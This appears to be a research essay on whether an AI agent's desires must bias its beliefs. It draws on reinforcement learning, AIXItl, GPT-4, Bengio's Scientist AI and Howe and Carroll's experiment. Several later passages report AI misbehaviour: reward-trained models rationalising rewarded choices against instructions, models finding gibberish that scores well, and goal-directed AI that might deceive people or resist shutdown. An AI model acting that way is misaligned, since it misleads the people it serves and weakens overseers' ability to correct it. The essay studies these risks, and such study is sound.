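P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α,

where pᵢ is the size of δ for that memory, ignoring its sign, plus a small constant so that no memory disappears for good. When α is 0, the choice is random again.

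Schaul and colleagues added this to DQN, a program that plays Atari games. The modified program did better on 41 of 49 games, and its median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. When they added it to a version of DQN that already used double Q-learning, the median across 57 games rose from 111% to 128%, and the new versions matched the old one's performance with 38% to 47% as much training.

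So an agent that gave up this kind of guidance would need about twice as much training to play equally well. That slowdown is significant but not crippling. It might be much greater where rewards are rare. Schaul and colleagues built an artificial task that gives a reward after n correct moves, which random play achieves with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An agent there could learn exponentially faster by replaying its memories in an ideal order than by replaying them at random.

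The price is a bias in what the program learns. Suppose it stores 100 memories of the engineer's gamble, 99 with a gain of 5 and one with a loss of 1,000. If α is 1 and nothing corrects for the extra replays, its estimate V settles where

99 × (5 − V)² = (V + 1,000)²,

or about −87 instead of −5.05. The squares appear because a surprising memory both comes up more often and changes the estimate more each time it does.

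Multiplying each update by the weight (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of memories, removes the bias completely when β is 1. But *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that the weights slow down learning from the memories that the method highlights. Schaul and colleagues therefore raise β gradually and reach 1 only at the end of training. They reason that a little bias does no harm early on, when the program's estimates are changing anyway. Researchers still use this compromise. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on language models and models that also process images, describes the same correction, with β rising from a small value to 1.

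This method also gives bad surprises the same priority as good ones of the same size. Schaul and colleagues tried favouring good surprises, which they thought might be more informative, but their preliminary experiments were inconclusive.

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, asked which memory an agent should recall at each moment to make the best decisions later. Their answer multiplies two quantities:

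value of recalling = gain × need

Need is how often the agent expects to be in the situation the memory concerns, with later visits counting for less. *Exploring replay* explains that gain depends on whether the memory would change what the agent does there. Gain is the value of what the agent would do after the update minus the value of what it would have done before, both judged by its updated estimates.

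Suppose the engineer plans to use a steel bracket, which she values at 10, instead of an aluminium one, which she values at 8. If remembering a steel bracket that cracked would lower her estimate for steel to 5, she would switch to aluminium and gain 8 − 5 = 3. Remembering a success might raise her estimate for steel to 15, but the gain would be 0 because she already planned to use steel. If she expects to face this choice twice and doesn't discount the second occasion, remembering the crack is worth 6 and remembering the success is worth 0. An agent that followed this rule perfectly would spend no time on reassuring thoughts about a plan it had already chosen, which is almost the opposite of motivated reasoning.

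A real agent can't follow Mattar and Daw's theory perfectly, because to calculate the gain from recalling a memory, it would have to know what the memory contains first. Mattar and Daw say their theory identifies the best memories in principle but doesn't explain how an agent could find them efficiently. A realistic agent would need to guess, probably with a learned score like Byrnes's thought evaluator, and the guess could be wrong in the way he describes. The abstract of *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* suggests that a fault in this mechanism might underlie rumination and craving.

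The brain seems to use some of its replay for purposes other than the decision at hand. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which the researchers interpret as a way of preserving memories. An AGI's designer could likewise reserve some of the agent's thinking for neglected topics and leave the rest for whatever looked most valuable.

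### World models that represent only what matters

Reward doesn't train the world model in Byrnes's picture of the brain, but some successful programs work differently. MuZero, which DeepMind researchers described in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned for itself. The researchers trained the model to predict only what its planner needs: rewards, the value of each position, and which moves to consider. They didn't train it to predict what the board or screen would look like.

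Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse models of this kind. They choose a set of policies (rules for acting) and a set of functions that assign values to situations. A model is good enough for those sets if, for every policy and value function in them, it gives the right answer for

expected reward + γ × expected value of the next situation.

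Such a model can be wrong about almost everything else. For example, half of the engineer's brackets might hold 100 kg and half might hold nothing, while her model predicts that every bracket will hold 50 kg. If a customer pays her for each kilogram a bracket can hold, the model predicts her average income correctly. If another customer wants brackets that always hold at least 40 kg, the model predicts that all of them will qualify, but half will fail.

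Adding the second customer's requirements to the set would rule her model out. Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer models give the right answers as the sets of policies and value functions grow, and that only a perfect model of the environment remains when the sets include every policy and every value function.

Desire influences the world model here, but not wishfully, because the model has to predict bad outcomes as accurately as good ones. The agent loses knowledge it might want later. That may be worthwhile for an agent with one permanent goal, since it can devote its limited capacity to what affects that goal.

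### An optimistic model that learned faster

Engineers usually train an agent's model to be accurate and its policy to get reward. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues train both to do the same thing, which is to produce paths that are realistic and bring high returns. In environments that involve chance, the model this favours is optimistic. Leaving aside limits on what the model can represent, it gives a path the probability

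q(path) = p(path) × R(path) / Σ p × R,

where p is the path's true probability and R is its return, which has to be positive.

Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of returning 10 and a 90% chance of returning 1. Under the model, the estimated chance of success is (0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53%. An agent that believed this estimate would expect an average return of about 5.7, but the true average is 1.9.

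The method avoids this mistake by adding log(p/q) to the logarithm of the reward, where p is a path's probability in reality and q is its probability in the model. This penalises the agent for paths that are less likely in reality than in the model. In the example, multiplying each return by p/q gives 1.9 for both outcomes, which is the true average. The exact match comes from a more complicated version of the method, which the researchers didn't turn into an algorithm. In the version they used, the corrected figure can't exceed the true one. The agent doesn't know p, so it trains a separate classifier to tell real events from ones the model generated, and uses the classifier to estimate p/q.

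One test of the method used a 10 × 10 grid where random noise pushed the agent into neighbouring squares. In the learned model, the noise tended to push the agent towards the goal. An agent trained with this model solved the task faster than one that used Q-learning with a perfectly correct model. A related method, VMBPO, doesn't take the logarithm of the reward. In a small test, it chose a square with a slightly higher reward, though "wind" removed the agent from that square half the time, and it received less reward overall. Planning by assuming success leads to the same kind of error, as described in the previous section.

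Of all these results, the grid experiment comes closest to showing that accurate beliefs slow a learner down. But Eysenbach and colleagues only hypothesize that optimism explains why their agent outperformed the Q-learner. They inspected the learned model and confirmed that it was optimistic, but the two agents also had different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimism.

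In harder simulated robot tasks, the correction, which penalised the agent for going where its model was unrealistic, also discouraged exploration and lowered performance. The researchers dropped the penalty for these tasks and kept the optimistic model. The resulting agent did about as well as a leading method with an ordinary model on three movement tasks, and better on a set of manipulation tasks. In one task, its model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it.

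That looks like a trade of accuracy for competence, but the agent kept its records of what really happened because it needed them to train the classifier. A designer could use the same records to train a second, accurate model for forecasts alongside the optimistic one. This would take more computing power but no more experience.

### Learning more from good news

In all of these methods, the agent's values guide its attention or imagination, and most of the methods include a way to correct the result. Some simulations suggest that agents can also benefit from an uncorrected distortion.

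Consider a learner that estimates how often an option pays off, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. After each try, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the result. If it moves further after wins than after losses, and k is the ratio between the two rates, then its estimate for an option that really wins with probability p settles on average at

Q = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

When k = 1, this equals p. The table shows what happens when the learner moves four times as far after good news as after bad news, or the reverse.

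| True chance of winning | Estimate, favouring good news (k = 4) | Estimate, favouring bad news (k = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.69 |

When wins are rare, favouring good news nearly doubles the gap between the two options, from 0.10 to 0.19, so the learner is less likely to confuse them. Cazé and van der Meer (2013), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, showed that unequal rates can improve choices for this reason. When wins are common, with chances of 80% and 90%, favouring good news shrinks the gap to 0.03, while favouring bad news widens it to 0.19. So these results don't support optimism in general, because the best direction for the bias depends on how common wins are.

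In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated a learner that chooses between options with unknown odds and also sees what the options it passed over would have paid. It learns more from good news about the option it chose, and more from bad news about the others. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* calls this a confirmation bias, although it favors a choice the learner has just made and doesn't require an earlier belief. In the simulations, the biased learner earned more than an unbiased one.

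The formula above illustrates why. Suppose one option wins 60% of the time and another 40%, and the learner moves its estimates three times as far after news that favours its choice as after news that doesn't. If it keeps choosing the better option, its estimates settle at about 0.82 and 0.18, a gap of 0.64 instead of the real 0.20. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 then affects the comparison between the two estimates, an unbiased learner would pick the worse option about 16% of the time, and the biased one less than 0.1% of the time. Lefebvre and colleagues conclude that a learning rule that looks flawed can maximise reward "if decisions are made with finite computational precision".

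The same bias can also keep the learner choosing the worse option. If an unlucky start leads it to keep choosing the 40% option, its estimates settle at 0.67 for that option and 0.33 for the better one, even though it sees the results of both every time. An unbiased learner with the same information would eventually settle at 0.40 and 0.60. The biased learner could also get stuck this way if the odds changed after it had formed a preference. This may be why the title of a later study of groups, *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, refers only to moderate bias.

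The estimates are also useful only for choosing between the options that the learner has been comparing. In the table, a learner that favours good news rates the 20% option at 0.50, so it would refuse to swap that option for a certain payment of 0.30, although the option is really worth 0.20. The engineer could safely overrate all her brackets if she only had to pick one, but she also has to decide whether the widget is safe enough to ship.

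A machine shouldn't need the distortion. If noise enters when the agent compares its estimates, a designer can get the same protection by keeping the estimates accurate and magnifying the difference between them just before the comparison. Neurons may not be able to do this, because their firing rates have a limited range, but ordinary computer arithmetic is precise enough that this noise hardly matters. If the estimates themselves are noisy because the agent has seen too few results, magnifying the difference won't help much, and the agent would do better to collect more results.

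People do seem to learn in this lopsided way. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reviews evidence that learning rates show the same asymmetry across contexts and species, and argues that it makes learners too optimistic about their rewards. But an agent that learns unequally from good and bad outcomes may be following the evidence rather than thinking wishfully. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, researchers varied how much information good and bad outcomes carried, and people learned more from whichever kind was more informative.

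In other accounts, the distortion comes after learning. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) models motivated reasoning as a two-stage decision. The mind first works out the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, then consciously believes whichever hypothesis has the highest expected value. In Rigoli's example, believing in climate change is worth 10 to someone if it is real and 2 if it isn't. If the person's evidence gives it a 20% chance of being real, believing in it has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If believing that it is a hoax is worth only 2, the person believes in climate change even though their evidence makes it unlikely.

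A mind built like this computes an accurate probability before distorting it. A designer could leave out the distortion, and the agent could act on the accurate probability. It would lose only whatever it gains from holding the distorted belief itself, such as a clear conscience or the approval of friends.

### Whether useful beliefs have to be accurate

A broader argument for distortion comes from evolutionary theory. Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and their colleagues defend a theorem they call "fitness beats truth", which compares two ways of perceiving the world. One works out the most likely state of the world and acts on that, while the other works out only which action has the highest expected payoff. According to the theorem, the second never does worse on average and usually does better, so evolution should favour it.

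The engineer's gamble shows how this can happen. An agent that considered only the most likely state of the world, in which the widget works, would ship it and expect to gain 5. An agent that calculated the expected payoff would find it was −5.05 and refuse. But a reasoner who accurately believed there was a 1% chance of disaster would also calculate −5.05. The theorem shows that an agent loses by discarding its uncertainty, which an ideal Bayesian reasoner doesn't do.

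The argument is more persuasive when an agent can make only a few distinctions. Suppose water comes in four levels of saltiness, the middle two are good to drink, and an animal can sort water into only two groups. If it sorts water into "less salty" and "more salty", each group will contain both good and bad water. An animal that sorts water into "drinkable" and "undrinkable" will always choose well, even though it can't tell the saltiest water from the freshest.

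Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reply in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that perception usually has to serve many goals. Someone may want a stick for firewood at one moment and as a weapon the next, but it looks the same either way. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving accurately disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

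The water example shows why. Suppose the animal also wants to preserve meat, which requires water from the two saltiest levels. From freshest to saltiest, the four levels are then useful for neither purpose, for drinking only, for both, and for preserving only. An animal that sorts water by its usefulness for both goals therefore needs four categories, one for each level of salt. The proof by Grimm and colleagues leads to the same conclusion by a different argument, since only a true model is right for every policy and every way of valuing the results.

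Berke and colleagues assume that perception can't rebuild itself for each new goal. An agent that could do so might manage with simplified pictures of the world, but it would still need to keep accurate information somewhere to build each new one. The grid experiment offers limited evidence that an optimistic model can still be useful for other tasks. When Eysenbach and colleagues reused their model, it didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks and could speed up learning on hard tasks similar to the original. However, all of these tasks took place on the same small grid, and the agent could still correct its model.

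A general agent is much more like the animal with many goals than like a learner that chooses between the same two options forever. The engineer may use what she knows about a bracket to choose a supplier, set a price, warn a customer or design a chair next year, and an error that helped her with one of these would probably hurt her with another. She still won't have time to study every bracket equally closely, and her current goals are a sensible guide to which ones deserve more attention. Current goals are a less reliable guide in original science, because a scientist often can't tell which neglected fact a later theory will depend on.

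## Whether an agent that cannot direct its own thinking can do original science

If an agent could do original science without choosing what to think about, a designer could prevent its desires from influencing its beliefs without removing any ability a scientist needs. Byrnes doubts that such an agent is realistic. But his two examples of agents that can't direct their own thinking, AIXItl and GPT-4, have very different limitations, and neither is a clean test of his premise.

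### An agent that runs every program

AIXItl is a cut-down version of AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter (2003) defines in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could finish this calculation, so AIXItl uses only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps before each action.

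Hutter measures the value of a program p as

V(p) = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (future reward that p would earn in q),

where the sum covers every environment q that fits the agent's history. If one environment takes ten more bits to describe than another, it counts about a thousandth as much. AIXItl can't compute V either, so each program has to supply an estimate of its own V along with its suggested action.

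Before it does anything, AIXItl goes through every possible string of symbols of a certain length and looks for proofs that a program never overestimates its own V. It discards any program without such a proof. Then, before each action, it

1. runs all the remaining programs on its history so far, and replaces the estimate of any program that runs out of time with zero;
2. finds the program with the highest estimate;
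3. takes the action which that program suggests, and observes the result.

There can be 2^l programs, and each may run for t steps, so choosing each action takes up to about t × 2^l steps. Even with l = 100, which is room for about a dozen characters of text, there are roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer that got through a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to choose a single action. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, and every extra bit doubles the number of strings to check.

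Hutter describes this as "blind exhaustive search" and thinks it inferior to human thinking only in the computing time it needs. If some program can outperform human intelligence, he expects AIXItl to do so too, given enough extra time. But AIXItl can't use a program, even one that does brilliant physics, unless someone can prove that the program's estimates are never too high.

So Byrnes's premise about science depends heavily on the word "realistically". AIXItl also fits badly with his longer list of what an agent might lose, which includes sample efficiency. Hutter deliberately separated how much data an agent needs from how much computing it does. AIXI should learn from very few observations, but the computing it requires makes it hopeless.

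The rule against overestimating also protects AIXItl from the optimizer's curse. Like the engineer choosing among her ten designs, it picks the program with the highest estimate, but it considers only estimates that don't exceed a program's V. The program it picks is therefore worth at least its estimate by Hutter's measure. However, running AIXItl would take more computing than anyone could afford.

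AIXItl can partly direct itself. It chooses its actions to get reward, and they affect what it observes next, so an AIXItl working as an engineer could decide whether to run a stress test. But it can't choose what to think about, because it runs every program before every action, however unpromising the program has been.

But one of those programs might direct its own thinking. Programs keep their working notes from one action to the next, so a self-directing program could carry out a long investigation inside AIXItl and choose AIXItl's action whenever its estimate was the highest. If AIXItl ever did original science, it might well do it this way. A program that avoided thinking about flaws in its plans would tend to overestimate its own value, and the proof requirement should then exclude it. This suggests that an agent can direct its thinking without wishful estimates if someone checks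 it thoroughly enough, but the only check available here takes an absurd amount of computation.

### What GPT-4 could direct

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then used reinforcement learning to make it give answers that people rated highly. GPT-4 did not choose which documents it learned from. Its training also ended before the public used it, so conversations with users did not change its network.

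It had a little control over its own thinking. Every word it wrote became part of the input for the next word, so when a user asked it to work through a problem step by step, the early steps affected the later ones. If it began a list of the widget's possible flaws with vibration, it would probably go on to consider loose screws. But its reward training depended mostly on whether people liked the answer, which is a poor way to learn which lines of thought lead to discoveries.

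The reward training also makes GPT-4 an impure example of an agent that only predicts text. Such an agent's only reason to favour a conclusion is that people tend to write it, whereas GPT-4 also had some reason to favour conclusions that would please its raters. GPT-4 may also have failed to do original science because it had no lasting memory of its work and no dependable way to check it, rather than because it couldn't direct its thinking. To separate these explanations, Byrnes would need a system that had such a memory and a way to check its work but still couldn't direct its thinking.

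### Why discovery seems to need evaluation

Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which reward teaches a person which thoughts to pursue, suggests a reason to expect such a system to fail. A thinker has to divide time between different kinds of thinking, such as making a plan and looking for flaws in it. Byrnes thinks an agent has to compare the value of these on a single scale, and that it will do this more flexibly if it learns how than if a programmer writes the rule.

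Suppose a proof has ten steps, with ten options at each step. A mathematician who can only check finished proofs may have to try ten billion of them. One who can recognise a correct step as soon as he takes it needs at most ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Real mathematicians are somewhere in between, because they have an imperfect sense of which steps are promising. In Byrnes's account, that sense comes from the thought evaluator, and a wish for a particular answer can influence their thinking through the same evaluator.

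Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made a similar case against what he calls ordinary generative AI. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. A language model can easily produce variations, but if it can't tell which are good, it has no reason to build on a good one, and the idea is lost.

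He doesn't think this applies to every AI system. His examples of machines that make real discoveries include AlphaGo, which found a famous and unexpected move in Go, AlphaProof, which works on mathematics, and the programming tool Claude Code. All of them have some way of evaluating what they produce, by checking whether a Go move makes winning more likely, a proof is valid, or a program passes its tests. The Decoder adds that nobody knows how far this approach will extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

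Sutton's argument only partly supports Byrnes's. Sutton argues that something has to do the evaluating, but it needn't be the agent's own motivation. A proof checker evaluates proofs without wanting any particular theorem to be true. Another of Sutton's examples, AlphaFold, predicted the shapes of proteins without choosing which proteins to study or what to learn from. Byrnes could fairly reply that people had already chosen the question and collected the data, so much of the original science was theirs.

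Similarly, the proof checker can verify the ten-step proof, but it can't determine whether an unfinished idea is worth another month of the mathematician's time. To decide that, he has to guess where the idea might lead. Byrnes's premise is most plausible for guesses like this, which nobody can check quickly in most of science.

### Learning from reward instead of examples

*Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model by prediction can limit its reasoning even if reward training follows. A model that sees sums such as 5 + 3 = 8 can improve its predictions without learning to add, by learning that an equals sign tends to follow the second number. Internet text also tends to give people's conclusions without the steps that led to them. Han and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such text learns habits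 that later reward training can't fully undo.

Their main evidence comes from games of Go on a small 9 × 9 board. One program learned only from the results of its games. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned from results, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier play. The first program won 66% of its games against the second when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stricter. It won every game against a third program that learned only by imitation.

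The penalty seems to cause much of this. Han and colleagues say that without it, and with unlimited training, both methods could arrive at the same best strategy. But they add that engineers can't simply drop the penalty for language models, because the models then find gibberish that scores well.

Han and colleagues also asked six language models to write simple programs in two deliberately strange programming languages, with the rules included in the prompt. The models averaged 12% in Brainf**k and 29% in Befunge. The researchers report that o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason using rewards, did far better than the rest, and they think its training probably helped. But o1 didn't have this advantage in Befunge. After four examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly 98% of the time and o1 only 83%, and none of the six could write a program for factorials. These models are from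 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

An agent can learn from reward and still have very little control over its own learning. The Go program had more control than GPT-4, because the moves it chose determined which positions it learned from. But it couldn't decide that it had played enough openings and should study endgames.

### Models trained on their own chains of thought

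Since Byrnes wrote his post, AI companies have moved language models some way towards directing their own thinking. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes a chain of thought before it answers. To train such a model, developers have it attempt a problem many times and then make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Over many problems, the model can learn when to check a calculation, when to give up on an approach and what to try next. This is much closer to reinforcement learning on thoughts than any training GPT-4 had.

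This is still less control than Byrnes has in mind when he describes an agent that applies its full intelligence and motivation to its own thinking. The model chooses its next step, but the company chooses the problems, the reward and most of the data. If this much control is enough to expose a model to motivated reasoning, as Byrnes's other premise suggests, these models should already show signs of it.

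If one of these models did original science, that wouldn't refute Byrnes's dilemma, because he never said that agents with some control over their thinking would fail. A discovery by a model that had only learned to predict text would be a much clearer counterexample.

It is hard to say how much of the ability of o1 and its successors comes from reward and how much from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining is clearly important. Han and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible in ordinary language, where a model chooses from about 40,000 tokens, or pieces of text. There are about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers, so a model that started by guessing would almost never earn a reward. After pretraining, enough of its first attempts are sensible for it to learn from reward.

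In some cases a checker could replace the reward training. Suppose a model with nothing but pretraining finds a valid proof once in every 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts and a computer checks them all, the chance of at least one valid proof is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

This model needs only more computing, without anyone teaching it which thoughts to pursue. But if it finds a valid proof only once in a trillion attempts, the method is nearly as impractical as AIXItl, and the model needs some way to tell which unfinished attempts to continue. The fairest test of Byrnes's premise would give a pretrained model and a reward-trained one the same checker and the same amount of computing, and see whether the pretrained one could solve any problem that mathematicians hadn't. The result would apply only to fields that have a checker.

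### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that an AI with goals may deceive people or resist being shut down. They propose the most developed alternative, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it, and they think it could do scientific research.

Their design has two main parts. One generates theories that might explain the data. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. As in AIXI, a theory with a longer description starts out less probable. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after it answers.

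To do research, the Scientist AI would also have to suggest experiments. Bengio and colleagues would have it favour those with the highest expected information gain, meaning those that should do most to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right:

information gain = Σ P(theory) × P(result | theory) × log₂ [P(result | theory) / P(result)]

The sum covers every combination of theory and result. Suppose some of the engineer's brackets have cracked, and she thinks cold and vibration are equally likely causes. She could freeze a bracket and keep it still. If cold is the cause, it will crack 90% of the time, and if vibration is the cause, 10% of the time. Overall it has a 50% chance of cracking, so the information gain is

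0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits,

out of the one bit it would take to settle the question. If she froze a bracket and shook it as well, it would crack 90% of the time under either theory, and she would learn nothing.

A real scientist has far too many possible experiments to do this calculation for each one, so the Scientist AI would train a neural network to estimate the answer. It would pick an experiment, choose one of its theories at random according to their probabilities, and simulate a result that the theory might produce. If it picked the freezing test and the cold theory, and simulated a crack, it would give the network log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 as a training example. If it simulated no crack, the figure would be −2.32. Over many examples, the network's estimate for the freezing test should settle near the average, 0.53. A second network would then learn to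 propose experiments with high estimates more often. People would carry out the experiments, and the results would join the data for the next round.

This procedure doesn't depend on what the engineer hopes to find. She may dread finding that vibration is the cause, because she would have to redesign the motor, but the freezing test is still worth 0.53 bits. The Scientist AI wouldn't avoid the test for that reason, as she might.

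The procedure also doesn't rank questions by importance. A test of why the widget's paint fades could easily yield more bits of information than a test of why its brackets crack. People would have to decide which theories the system should try to tell apart, and their hopes might affect that decision. But the people would be steering the research, and the Scientist AI's answers could still be right for the data it had.

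### Whether it directs its own thinking

The Scientist AI is a detailed version of the agent that was hard to place in Byrnes's dilemma. It picks experiments by a fixed rule and ignores what it hopes to find. Its training would use imagined results, so it would not be rewarded for the results of real experiments. That leaves little room for motivated reasoning, so Byrnes has to explain why the Scientist AI would fail at original science.

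His best answer is probably that the system would have trouble thinking of new theories. The formula for information gain can compare only theories the system already has, and it assigns little value to testing one that looks improbable. If the engineer had started with a 0.1% chance that cold was the cause, the same freezing test would have scored only about 0.0025 bits, some 200 times less. This is usually sensible, since she can't test everything. But if she had badly underrated the cold theory, following the formula would also lead her to skip the test that could correct her. The Scientist AI could persist in an error this way without wanting it to be true.

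Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that probable theories are hard to find. They compare the search to finding all the world's mountains when you can barely see and have only an altimeter. The searcher can learn how high a spot is only by going there. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where else to look, but nothing guarantees that he will find every mountain. The researchers would start the system off with every existing human theory so that it at least wouldn't overlook those. That helps with evaluating known ideas, but original science often depends on new ones.

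The part of the Scientist AI that generates theories would learn where to look, in a sense from reward. Its training method makes it produce a theory more often the better the theory scores, and the score combines how simple the theory is with how well it explains the data. The Scientist AI would therefore learn to prefer some thoughts to others, much as a brain does in Byrnes's account. But a theory in which the widget fails would score as well as an equally simple theory in which it works, if both fitted the evidence equally well. In Kunda's terms, the AI would have an accuracy goal but not a directional one.

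This is probably the strongest reply to Byrnes, because it questions whether an agent that ranks its own thoughts must have wishes about the answer. He could respond that how well an unfinished idea fits the evidence is a bad guide to its promise. A new theory may fit the data worse than the old one until someone has spent years on it, and a scientist who keeps working on it is betting on where it will lead. A machine might learn to make such bets with accuracy as its only aim. But it would be judging thoughts by their expected consequences, and it might learn to favor its own theories for reasons other than accuracy.

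More recent work from Bengio's group seems to leave room for this possibility. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It can answer at once or get help from an Explainer, which learns to suggest intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor judges those statements and averages over them. Any agency the system needs, "e.g., for creative thought", goes into separate code that people can inspect, and the Predictor can block any proposal from that code that looks too dangerous.

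They try to keep agency out of the part that estimates probabilities, but they don't claim that creative thought is possible without it. For instance, the separate code might ask the Predictor only for reasons why the widget will work. The answers could mislead the engineer, but if she then asked how likely the widget was to fail, the Predictor's answer shouldn't depend on the code's goal.

That protection could weaken when the Predictor learns from new experiments, if the code chose them. The 2026 paper requires that nobody has picked the data to mislead the Predictor, and a set of experiments chosen by someone hoping for a particular result might come close to violating this. The paper's main safeguard is to label the data carefully, so that most documents go in as "someone claimed this", with the source and date, rather than as plain facts. This would help with the fifty stories about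 violent socialists, but to discount them fully the Predictor would also need to know that somebody had gone looking for them. Bengio and colleagues set out what the labelling has to achieve, but don't give a finished method.

They do prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm. But the proof doesn't cover whether the Predictor could come up with a new theory. They also say that how well it would predict in practice depends on further assumptions.

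The system's memory involves a similar trade between safety and self-direction. The 2025 design would remember nothing from one question to the next, partly so that it couldn't develop plans of its own. A human scientist relies on years of half-remembered failures to decide what to try next. Bengio and colleagues note that feeding the system's answers and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent. In their research cycle, new results do return to the system, but people decide which experiments to run. The scientists and the machine together might therefore direct their thinking very well, but the motivation would come from the scientists, whose desires would presumably still bias their reasoning.

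Nobody can test the full design yet. Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from donors. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars more, and LawZero's announcement of the funding described Scientist AI as still in development (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. They will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block actions that look too risky, which requires good predictions but no new theories.

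## Motivated reasoning in language models trained by reward

Several experiments since 2025 seem to find motivated reasoning in language models trained by reward. But most of these experiments measure what a model writes, and a model can write a biased argument for more than one reason.

Suppose the engineer tells a customer that her bracket is sound, despite having evidence that it isn't. She may believe it, or she may know better and say it to make the sale. Or she may have already decided to ship the bracket and be filling in a form that requires reasons. Her wishes have distorted a belief only if she thinks the bracket is sound.

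To find out whether she believes her false claim about the bracket, one could ask her about it when she has nothing to sell. She would still make the claim if she believed it, but probably not if it was only a sales pitch. To learn whether her reasons affect her decision, one could ask for the decision before she gives any reasons, then show her an argument for the opposite and see whether she changes her mind. Researchers can run versions of these tests on a language model, whose "beliefs" here are the information its answers and actions draw on.

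### Rewarding one choice and asking for another

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained four copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, each to favour a different kind of choice. Two copies gave advice about a safe option with a middling outcome and a risky one that could turn out better or worse. One was trained to favour the safe option and the other the risky one. The remaining two compared a payoff now with a larger one later, and each was trained to favour one of them.

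Training took ten rounds, each covering about 230 questions. The model wrote 16 responses to every question, reasoning before it answered. The researchers then trained it to make the highest-scoring response to each question more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The score depended on the advice and the formatting, not on the quality of the reasoning.

The model then received about 60 new questions, with instructions to follow the opposite principle. For example, a copy trained to prefer immediate payoffs had to apply a list of principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed such instructions less often and more often produced arguments that the principles supported the choice training had rewarded. In one response, the model chose the immediate payoff and played down the larger one, writing "I may not even need it in a year".

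Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose steadily over the ten rounds. Howe and Carroll show this rise only in graphs. They ran each experiment once, so it's hard to tell how much the results would vary if the experiments were repeated.

To check the judge, one of the researchers scored 50 responses from the eighth round of the copy trained to prefer immediate payoffs. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Merging the scale into two categories, 1–2 and 3–5, gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.802. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so this is good agreement. But neither rater was blind to what the model was supposed to do, so they could both have mistaken an argument for motivated reasoning simply because it ended in disobedience.

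The prompt also encouraged the model to justify itself, because Howe and Carroll asked what it thought was correct before having it work through the principles. When they told the model to follow the principles directly, it did so more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

The experiment supports part of Byrnes's mechanism, because rewarding a conclusion changed the thoughts that led to it. However, the researchers rewarded the same kind of advice whether or not it was good. If they had rewarded only correct answers to arithmetic problems, the same process would have favoured thoughts that lead to correct answers.

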